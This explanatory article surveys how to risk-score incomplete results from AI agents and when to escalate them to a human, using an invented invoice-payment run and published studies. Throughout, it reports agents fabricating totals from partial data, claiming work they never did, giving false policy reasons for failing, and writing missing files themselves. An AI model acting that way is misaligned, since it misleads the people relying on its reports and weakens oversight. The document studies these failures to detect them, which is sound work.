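# Risk scoring of incomplete results from AI agents, and when a score should send the work to a human

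## What an incomplete result is and what it means to escalate it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as databases, files and web services. Companies use agents for office work, customer service and programming, and the results are often unfinished or based on incomplete data. The agent sometimes reports the shortfall, but it may also report success. Either way, a person or a program has to decide what to do with the result. Two common aids are a risk score, which is a number that estimates how likely the result is to be wrong, and escalation, which means handing the result or a decision to a human before it takes effect.

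### One run with two gaps

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to total the unpaid invoices from its 12 suppliers and schedule the payments. The company owes a total of $300,000, but nobody there knows the figure yet. The agent reads the list of suppliers at step 1, then queries each supplier's records in turn at steps 2 to 13. It adds up the amounts at step 14, puts the payments in the bank's queue at step 15, and ends the run with a message to the accounts department.

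Two of the queries go wrong. The query for supplier 7 times out at step 8, and the agent gets an error message instead of $60,000 of invoices. The query for supplier 9, at step 10, returns a success code but only 50 of the 80 invoices. Nothing in the response shows that the other 30 are missing. At $500 each, they come to $15,000. The agent adds up the invoices it has and gets $225,000.

A step here is one action by the agent together with whatever the tool returns. A run is one complete attempt at the task, including every step and the final output. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call it by its common name, "trajectory", in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The harness is the code that surrounds the model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the agent as the model plus the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what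 goes into the model's input, which tools the model may call, when checks run and when the run must stop. In the invoice case, the harness sends the queries and stops waiting for supplier 7 after a fixed time. It could also hold back the payments at step 15.

Supplier 7's gap is reported, because the tool returned an error, while supplier 9's is unreported. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "signalled" failures, such as a timeout or a server error, and "unsignalled" ones, where the status still reads "ok" but the content is empty, redacted, corrupted or cut short. Short pages like supplier 9's occur in practice. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a test of 14 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data)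 in which each was asked for more records per page than it allows. Six returned fewer records than requested, with a success code and no error.

An empty response is even harder to interpret. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of a query to one vendor's search service, looking for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The correctly written query returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned zero. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out. All four responses carried a success code. So zero rows from a supplier may mean that the company owes nothing, or that the query was written incorrectly.

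Completeness is the share of the required parts that is present, and it depends on what one counts. In the invoice run, 11 of 12 suppliers responded (92%), 10 of 12 are complete (83%), and the total covers 75% of the money. A reader who knew only about the timeout would calculate 92%.

A result can be mostly complete and still unusable. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks and measured both the share of local goals met and the share of tasks that satisfied every final requirement. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals but completed none of the tasks successfully.

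### Kinds of incomplete result

The agent may leave part of the work unattempted, for example by querying eight suppliers, skipping the rest, and writing its closing message. This can happen well before the agent runs out of budget. Liu and colleagues found that in 54.0% of failed final answers on their largest tasks, the agent had met fewer than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its allowed tool calls, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which the agent declared itself done with 8 of 21 required cells filled, and a separate auditing step rejected the claim.

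A step or time limit may also cut a run off. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), some runs hit the step limit only because the task was long. The agent had to collect several invoice e-mails, download the attachments and write one message. A cut-off run can look better than it is if the checks cover only part of the task. *EmailBench* (2026) describes an inbox-sorting run that passed all six fixed checks but reached the iteration limit before finishing the workflow or reporting its final counts.

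When its input is truncated, an agent does all the work it knows of, but on incomplete data, as with supplier 9. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately degraded tool outputs in a test environment. One agent received half of the rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct figure was $48,750. Truncation can also happen inside the harness. In *Terminal-World* (2026), long command-line tasks overflowed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and a summary replaced the earlier history. An invoice agent could lose supplier 3's amounts this way well before step 14.

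A verdict of "not enough data" is also a result, and often the right one, but it can mislead about the reason. Sethi and colleagues distinguish an honest report, in which the agent says that a tool failed, from an "unfaithful refusal", in which it cites an unrelated policy or permission instead. If the invoice agent wrote that it was not allowed to access supplier 7's records, someone in accounts would request access, when the query only had to be retried.

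A result is also incomplete when the agent claims to have done work that it has not done. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents into 23 categories, including "reports actions it never took". One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

These kinds overlap, and a run that finished can still have most of them. *FilingLoop* (2026) tests agents on reviewing and revising corporate disclosures. Two versions of a system each completed 379 of 380 tasks, but 364 of the first version's completed tasks and 360 of the second's failed at least one requirement.

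### Silent failure, false success and honest failure

A silent failure is one that produces no signal that a person or program acts on. A failure is still silent if it only writes an error to a log that nobody reads. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) sets three conditions for a silent failure between an agent and a tool: the call appears successful, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and neither the user nor the agent receives adequate notice of that. A timeout that is reported to the user does not meet the third condition. All three are met when a call returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records".

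In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) defines false success, a narrower category, as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the system. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. In an honest failure, the agent reports that it could not do the task. Some failed runs don't clearly fit either label. When Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their closing messages, 361 were ambiguous, and in a second set of tests, 3,120 runs had stopped mid-task without making any claim. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) similarly points out that a task score of zero does not by itself establish that the agent falsely claimed completion.

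If the invoice agent reports that it has paid all 12 suppliers in full, that is a false success. If it reports that supplier 7's records were unavailable and that it therefore scheduled no payments, that is an honest failure. It could also report that it has paid everyone in full except supplier 7, whose query timed out. This message is accurate about $60,000 and wrong about $15,000, and a reader who sees one gap disclosed may well assume there are no others.

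Dependability engineering, the older study of how computer systems fail, uses "silent" in nearly the opposite sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a silent failure as one in which a component delivers no service at all, and a "fail-silent" system as one whose failures are silent to an acceptable extent. Engineers often want failures to be silent because missing output does less damage than wrong output. In this vocabulary, supplier 7's database failed silently, and supplier 9's had an "unsignaled" failure.

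### Scores, false alarms and misses

A risk score can come from the agent's own stated confidence, a statistical classifier trained on past runs, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's run. Suppose the invoice agent has run ten times. Two runs were wrong and scored 0.9 and 0.3. The other eight were right and scored 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in five runs scored 0.2 turns out wrong. Ten runs are too few to tell. Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful, because scoring every run 0.2 would match the failure rate here exactly but wouldn't help choose which run to review. Lin and colleagues make this point about constant scores in general.

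AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Two failures and eight successes make 16 pairs. The failure scored 0.9 ranks above all eight successes and the failure scored 0.3 ranks above six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing and the constant score both give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would change every stated probability but leave the AUROC at 0.875, so the two measures have to be read separately.

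Acting on a score requires a threshold, above which the result goes to a human. With a threshold of 0.5, a reviewer receives the runs scored 0.9 and 0.6, one of which is a real failure and the other a false alarm. The wrong run scored 0.3 is accepted, which is a miss. The automation rate, the share of runs accepted without review, is 80%, and one in eight of the accepted runs is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches both failures, but it raises the number of false alarms to two and reduces the automation rate to 60%. Real detectors involve the same tradeoff. When Advani's classifier flagged a tenth of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

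Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss would cause and how much effort a review takes. A score that measures only likelihood doesn't account for either.

### What can happen to the result

There are five basic responses to a result that may be incomplete.

| Response | What happens | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The result goes out unchanged | Accounts receives the $225,000 total and the bank makes the payments |
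| Release with the gap stated | The result goes out with a note of what is missing | The total carries the note "excludes supplier 7" |
| Retry | The agent or harness repeats the call or tries another source | A second query goes to supplier 7 |
| Withhold | The harness keeps the value back | Accounts receives no figure for supplier 9 |
| Escalate | A human decides before the result takes effect | A clerk checks the payments before the bank makes them |

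Whether a retry makes sense depends on the fault. Kaynar and colleagues wrote guidance for a second model that supervises the agent. Under their guidance, a timeout or a locked database warrants one or two retries, then a switch to another source or a report of the problem. A permission denial warrants no retry, and partial data warrants one retry, after which the data is treated as unavailable. The guidance fits supplier 7 well. For supplier 9, nothing prompts a retry, and if the database caps its pages at 50 rows, the same query will return the same 50 rows.

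Unlike stating a gap, retrying or withholding the result, escalation doesn't require a person or program to have found the gap first. The company could send every batch of payments above $100,000 to a clerk, who would then have to find the 30 missing invoices without help.

Mittal and colleagues call it under-escalation when an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and over-escalation when it asks although it should have gone ahead. Their Reddit sample has 276 reports of under-escalation and 81 of over-escalation, though they warn that such counts do not measure how often either happens. A company can also respond differently to different parts of one run. The accounts department can correct a total next week, so the company might release it with the gap stated. Money that has left the account is harder to get back, which is a reason to escalate the payments.

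### Four views and three questions

Researchers differ over who or what should choose among these responses. Some would score the whole run and escalate it if the score is above a threshold set from past runs. Others would call in a human only where the review saves more than it costs. The agent could also decide for itself when to ask for help. In a fourth approach, represented by Dip and colleagues, code in the harness tests each result and withholds any that fails, regardless of the model's own assessment.

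These views differ on three questions. Can a score detect a failure that looks like success, such as supplier 9's missing rows? Does a score at step 10 predict how the run will end, or does it mean little until step 15 is over? Will the clerk who receives the payments notice that 30 invoices are missing? A company can combine the methods instead of choosing one view. The harness could withhold supplier 9's figure after a failed row count, a score could rank the other results, and a cost rule could determine how many of them the clerk reads.

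## How missing data turns into a confident wrong answer

An agent that receives incomplete data often treats it as complete, which is a problem for all four views. Kaynar and colleagues studied how this happens in a test environment where they could break one tool at a time and compare the agent's answer with the correct one.

### Breaking one tool at a time

The environment had real files with enforced access permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, whose minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven, and gave each task a second route to the answer if the obvious one failed. They injected nine types of fault, one per run, at the first call that matched a chosen target. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, so a retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six types persisted however often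 the agent retried. One of these was partial data, where the call succeeded but the result was missing some rows or, in web responses, contained rescaled numbers.

Four agents attempted each task three times under every compatible fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. A separate model compared each final answer with the truth and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, so an agent that correctly adds up half the rows counts as fabricating even though it invented nothing. "Honest failure" includes runs that ended without an answer. Two other models labelled a sample of the runs and agreed on 94% of them.

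| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's success rate can be a poor guide to how it fails. The type of fault made an even larger difference than the model did.

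| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

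Agents fabricated in 38.3% of the 324 partial-data runs, more than twice the rate for any other fault. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. The rate when data was actually missing is probably higher, because in about 100 of the 324 runs the agent either never made the call that the fault targeted or made one whose output the fault could not degrade.

Agents that were denied permission mostly failed honestly, but they also had few ways to succeed. The test stopped them from changing a file's permissions, and only 6.6% of these runs ended with the right answer. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The 78.1% therefore partly reflects how hard the tasks had become.

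Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does. Their figures support this, but neither factor explains much by itself. The type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the choice of model accounts for 3.8%.

### Accepting the data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". In the run that reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, the tool returned half of the rows in the normal format, with no sign that there were more. The agent treated them as the whole table, added them up correctly and reported the sum as the total. Those rows contained about two-thirds of the revenue, so the size of the total was plausible. Singh and colleagues use the term "silent amplification" for this kind of step, where a fairly harmless tool limit becomes a serious error because the agent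 treats partial output as complete evidence.

Fabrication could also happen because an agent keeps retrying a broken call, fills its context with errors, and then makes something up as it runs out of steps. To test this, the researchers counted how often agents retried the same visibly failing call under the persistent faults.

| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
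| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

Agents that kept retrying mostly ended up admitting failure, so repeated failure is not the main source of fabrication. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest, because the partial-data runs raise the fabrication rate in the top row. They fall in that row because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails. When a tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how many times the agent retried.

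For partial and malformed data, the researchers instead counted how often the agent repeated the faulted call. In 554 of 609 runs (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

A further experiment kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the broken call returned: partial data, a valid but empty result, or a denial. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a denial. Harder tasks or more important calls therefore cannot explain the higher rate with partial data. The difference between partial data and a denial varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% and 33%.

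In the same experiment, correct answers were more common after a denial (60.5%) than with partial data (42.0%), while honest failures were about equally common (23.5% and 22.8%). Agents therefore found the second route to the answer more often after a denial than with partial data, which gave them no apparent reason to look for one.

Reasoning in writing before each action gives an agent some protection against fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication under partial data rose from 38% to 52%. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value helped with explicit errors, reducing fabrication under denied permission from 15% to 6%. It did not help under partial data (38% before, 40% after), presumably because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. A second model that monitored the agent also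 helped least with partial data.

### When agents do notice

Agents notice explicit errors more reliably than wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as travel booking and file management. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When a tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a list with one item missing, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it.

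Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. This may not conflict with the finding that written reasoning protects against fabrication, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared separate models and counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it.

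Truncation does not always mislead an agent. Sethi and colleagues asked for single values, such as one account's balance, and in some cases cut the response off before the value. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a value or gave a false reason for withholding it only 3.5% of the time. The rate was 45.3% when a redaction marker replaced the value, and zero when the tool reported an error. The truncation rate was probably lower than the 38.3% in the other study because the questions differed. An agent has nothing to report if the one balance it needs is missing, but it can still produce a total from 50 invoices when another 30 are missing.

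Telling an agent that a result was truncated helps somewhat. *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of coding agents, found that 76.9% of agents' next actions narrowed the search after a truncation notice that advised them how to do so, compared with 44.0% after a notice without advice. Narrowing a search is a good way to find one line of code, but calculating a total requires every page. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined the logs of software that passes tool results to coding agents and found no case of an agent requesting the second part of an overlong response. They have not confirmed this outside their own system.

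Ye and Dang found that when a search silently returned nothing, most of the agents' answers expressed some doubt. But the agents tried a different value before answering in only 11 of 94 runs, and none of those 11 recovered the data.

Newer models have similar problems. Dip and colleagues found that three frontier models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of cases with silently faulty data, compared with 74.0% for seven open models. Agents can also create the gap themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, on reviewing sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either didn't mention the gap or claimed a complete review.

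Agents sometimes give confident wrong answers despite clear evidence of failure. In case studies from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), the log contained messages such as "No results found!", but the agent gave a definite answer anyway. In the worst cases, it wrote the missing document itself, saved it under the requested filename and then used it as a source. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, likewise found agents replacing missing items with plausible alternatives. Unlike with silent ingestion, someone who read the log could find the original problem.

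### Eight weeks of a production system

Researchers chose the faults in most of these tests. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) instead documented failures that arose in everyday use of a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Many of these jobs collected information, summarised it with language models and sent the result to the owner's phone. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. Their causes fall into five classes.

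| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | 1 | A difference between the development and production computers disabled a monitoring program's own alarm |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
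| Errors turned into false content | 4 | A summary reported an industry crisis that did not exist |
| Skipped operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

The invented crisis began when a malformed character in text that a nightly job had collected cut a request short, and the server rejected the request with an error. The job logged this error to the same channel as its data, so the next program stored the error messages as if they were findings. A language model was then told to look for trends across subjects in them. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. The most important fix was to redirect the log messages to a separate channel.

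Here error text had replaced the missing data. A person would have recognised it at once, but the model's summary removed that clue. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into coherent, false output. This can also happen without a language model. In another incident, the model call failed and a simple fallback filter sent leftover headings as a weekly review, while the status file recorded that the model had worked.

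The failed backup was more like the supplier 9 case. The operating system had denied disk access to both the backup job and the tools Wu was using to investigate. The tools returned empty output, which was recorded as normal during the investigation. For weeks, there was no way to tell from that output whether access had been denied or there was nothing to find.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output, often because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of the incidents. Tests account for almost none of the discoveries because Wu excluded any failure they caught in time. A more informative review of the first 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them, and that in 12 cases nobody had thought to check for the cause.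 Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

Partial data can mislead a reviewing model too. Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output. The model found real errors, but it once reported a truncation that had not happened, because it had seen only a sample of the text.

The study covers one system with one owner, who designed it, classified the incidents and wrote the paper with help from Anthropic's Claude. Nobody independent checked the classification. The owner was an unusually attentive reader who knew what each digest should contain, so the 70% may not apply to a clerk reading an unfamiliar report. The study is also missing any incidents that nobody noticed.

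### What a score has to work with

The more complete a partial result looks, the less evidence of a problem a risk score can use. In the invoice run, the timeout for supplier 7 leaves an error in the log, and perhaps a retry and a caveat in the closing message. Supplier 9's response leaves no such trace, and it could look the same if the supplier really had only 50 invoices.

Any score computed from the log alone gives two identical logs the same value, even if one run is wrong and the other right. Like the constant score of 0.2 in the earlier example, such a score could be calibrated and still not help anyone decide which run to check.

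A more capable model would not necessarily help. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that a stronger model can correct a misreading of a tool's output but cannot supply a fact about completeness that the tool leaves out. That fact has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate count showing that supplier 9 has 80 invoices. Logs often contain weaker clues, such as a result of exactly 50 rows, which might suggest a page limit.

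How a system presents its results also affects whether a person or a risk score can detect missing data. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a flight-search assistant that should have had 74 records, but the search never ran. In one design, the model wrote a correctly formatted table of two invented flights, then invented three more when the user raised the price limit. Another design returned no rows, so the user could see that something was wrong and try again.

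A score that relies on visible trouble, such as retries, can also flag the wrong runs. Suppose a score flagged every run in the retry table with at least two retries. About 183 of the 213 flagged runs (86%) would be failures, but most of those were already reported as failures, and the flags would catch only about 19 of the 293 fabrications. All of these runs had deliberate faults, so the proportions would be different in ordinary use. The same problem can affect any score that is trained to predict failure without separating reported failures from confident wrong answers.

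## First view: give the whole run a risk score

Both gaps in the invoice run arose well before the agent wrote its closing message. According to the first view, a risk score should cover every step of the run, because a score for the final answer alone misses such failures.

### What a final-answer score leaves out

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, put the case in one line of algebra. Let A be 1 if a company accepts a result without review and 0 otherwise. Let V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if something went wrong upstream, such as a search that returned the wrong document. A run counts as failed if V or U is 1. The share of runs that failed but that the company accepts is then

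E[A·V] + E[A·(1 − V)·U],

where E stands for the average over all runs. The first term covers visible failures. The second covers runs whose answer looks fine although an earlier step failed.

Suppose the company accepts 80 of 100 invoice runs. Four of the 80 have an obviously wrong total, and another 12 have a plausible total that leaves out some invoices. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.12, so accepted failures make up 16% of all runs. A company that tracks only visible errors would count 4%. Tightening its final-answer score could bring the first term close to zero, but would reduce the second only if upstream failures also affected that score.

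Opoku and Banahene tested this on SQuAD, a public set of questions with the passages that answer them. A program had to pick the right passage from several, and the researchers made this harder after setting each score's threshold on earlier runs. They aimed to accept failures in at most 8% of runs. The rate was 31.7% with a final-answer score and about zero with a whole-run score, which also stopped more runs (68.6%, compared with 45.1%). Stopping more runs doesn't fully explain the lower failure rate. In a second test, a scripted agent retrieved a passage, answered from it and checked whether the passage supported the answer. The final-answer score stopped 58.8% of these runs and let through failures in 12.2%, while a whole-run score stopped 55.0% and let through failures in 1.0%.

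The result is partly due to how the researchers defined failure, since a right answer from the wrong passage counts against the final-answer score. A score based on retrieval alone also let through very few failures (0.1% and 0.9% in the two tests). To catch failures, the score had to include the step that failed, and a company seldom knows in advance which step that will be.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) prove in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that the best possible predictor using information from the whole run, including the last step, has an expected error no higher than the best one using only the last step's confidence. The proof does not cover a predictor fitted to a few hundred runs, which can do worse because of irrelevant information. They also show why the last step's confidence tends to overstate the run's chance of success. If a run has 15 independent steps that must all succeed,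 and each has a 98% chance, the run has a 74% chance of success, but confidence at the last step is still 98%.

### What goes into the score

The simplest input is the agent's own opinion. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) gave the model a transcript of its run up to the final action and asked whether it had succeeded. They recorded either the probability the model stated or the probability it assigned to the word "True". They compared these scores with other inputs on five models and four sets of tasks, three of them from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The "True" probability had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the fourth set, which tests multi-step tool use, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. A company could reverse a score that does worse than guessing (an AUROC below 0.5), but it would first need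 labelled runs from the same setting to detect the problem.

A second input is the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Low values suggest uncertainty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) covers only models with published weights because the full probabilities are unavailable for closed ones. Some vendors of closed models return some of these probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues used them for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The results depend heavily on how one combines the probabilities from different steps. For one model on the telecom tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan got an AUROC of 0.725 by averaging over all steps and 0.228 by using only the first. Of the 240 combinations of model, task set and formula they tried, 91 did worse than guessing.

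A third input is agreement between repeated runs. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times with some randomness and compared the results with the original run. One measure divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. In another, a separate model judges whether two runs reached the same outcome. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of input.

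| Input | Extra cost per run | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's own assessment | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs, six comparisons by a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome | Three more runs, three judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

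These averages overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use whichever version of each input worked best for each model and task set. A company would have to choose one beforehand. The task sets were also small, and the margin of error on a single AUROC was typically about ±0.10. Still, asking the model to assess its own run takes one call and performs nearly as well as the methods that need three more runs, so it is a sensible place to start.

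An agent that pays suppliers also can't safely repeat the job outside a test environment. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of success when they can fail in the same way. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, where the AUROC for agreement on the outcome fell to 0.342. In the invoice case, three more runs would probably receive the same 50 invoices from supplier 9 and agree on them.

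Other inputs describe what the agent did and the results it got. Opoku and Banahene suggest using tool-error flags, invalid outputs, disagreement between tools, and a measure of how well the retrieved material supports the answer. Supplier 7's timeout would raise a tool-error flag.

Repetition can show that an agent is stuck. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares each of the agent's messages or actions with its recent ones. It multiplies the similarity in meaning by the overlap in words, so the score is high only when both are high. This is meant to keep the score low for an agent that is working through a list, since the names change from one query to the next. But the word comparison ignores numbers, so an invoice agent that identified suppliers by number instead of company name would appear to repeat itself when it queried "supplier 7" and then "supplier 8".

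*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also measured stagnation, where steps bring the task no closer to completion. At the riskiest step of failed runs, repetition averaged 0.981 and stagnation 0.883. The researchers picked these steps with a risk score and looked only at failures, so the figures don't show how common these patterns are in successful runs.

Finally, a score can include the mismatch between an action and the observation that follows. Tayebati and colleagues calculate it as one minus the similarity in meaning between a tool call and the tool's response. A query for invoices that returns a login page would score high. Supplier 9's response would score low, because it contains 50 invoices from supplier 9, which is the kind of result the agent asked for.

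### Completeness by value

A score for incomplete results should also reflect how much is missing. Let w be the expected value of each item and x the share of that item that arrived. Completeness by value is the sum of w·x divided by the sum of w, and the missing share is one minus that.

Suppose supplier 7 accounted for 60% of the money owed, instead of 20% as in the original example, and the other suppliers' records were complete. After the timeout, the agent would have data from 11 of 12 suppliers, so the missing share would be 0.08 by count but 0.60 by value. The share by count would still be 0.08 if the missing supplier were owed $50.

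The expected values must come from outside the run, for example from last quarter's payments. They can be rough, since even a large error in them would leave the missing share far above 0.08. Value also depends on the task. If the agent had to confirm that each supplier has a valid tax number, every supplier would matter equally and a simple count would be right.

The missing share measures the size of the gap, which is part of the consequences, while the other inputs measure the chance of an error. A total that leaves out one supplier is wrong whether the supplier is owed $50 or $180,000. A company should therefore report the missing share beside the probability of failure, or learn from past runs how the two relate. Neither the features that Zhang and colleagues use nor the signals in TRACER include such a term. Ma and colleagues count an empty tool response as a sign of uncertainty, but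 they don't measure how much data it should have contained.

### From step risks to one number

Take a run of five steps with risks of 0.02, 0.02, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. There are several common ways to combine them.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 ÷ 5 | 0.08 |
| Weighted sum | Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Maximum | The third step alone | 0.30 |
| Combined risk, 1 − ∏(1 − s) | 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.37 |

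In the last rule, s is the risk of a step and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all steps. If the steps are independent, the product is the chance that every step succeeds.

The rules also respond differently to length. If the agent takes another 15 steps with a risk of 0.02 each, the mean falls to 0.04, the maximum stays at 0.30 and the combined risk rises to 0.54. In a long run, one bad step has little effect on the mean, while small errors in the step scores add up and can make the combined risk too high. If those 15 steps were harmless, the rise from 0.37 to 0.54 would be a false alarm.

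TRACER relies mainly on maxima. The risk of a step is the largest of up to four signals: how improbable the model's content words were, repetition, the mismatch between action and observation, and the mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The run's score is a weighted average of the risk of its riskiest step and the mean risk of its riskiest few. On τ²-bench, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 across nine combinations of three models and three domains, and it beat the four alternatives in all nine. Taking the largest signal at each step gave an average AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.702 for adding the signals.

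This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of input. When Bouchard and Chauhan scored each GPT-4o mini run by its least confident step, using token probabilities alone, the AUROC was 0.72 on the retail tasks and 0.24 on the telecom tasks. A company has to test the rule and the input together, because taking the maximum works only if the underlying signal is good.

None of these rules is guaranteed to give the true probability of failure, even if every step risk is exactly right. In 100 runs like the example, the third step fails in 30, the fourth in 5 and each of the others in 2. The number of failed runs is 30 if the other steps fail only when the third does, and 41 if no two steps fail in the same run. The true risk can therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.41, and it is 0.37 if the steps are independent. Opoku and Banahene prove that the combined-risk formula always gives a value between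 the largest step risk and the sum of all the step risks.

Both limits assume that one failed step ruins the run. If the agent can repair the error, the true risk may be below 0.30.

### When a measurement is missing

Suppose the check that gave the third step its 0.30 could not run, and the code recorded a zero. The combined risk would drop from 0.37 to 0.11, and the maximum from 0.30 to 0.05. The run would look safer only because the company knew less about it. In the combined-risk formula, a zero means the step certainly succeeded.

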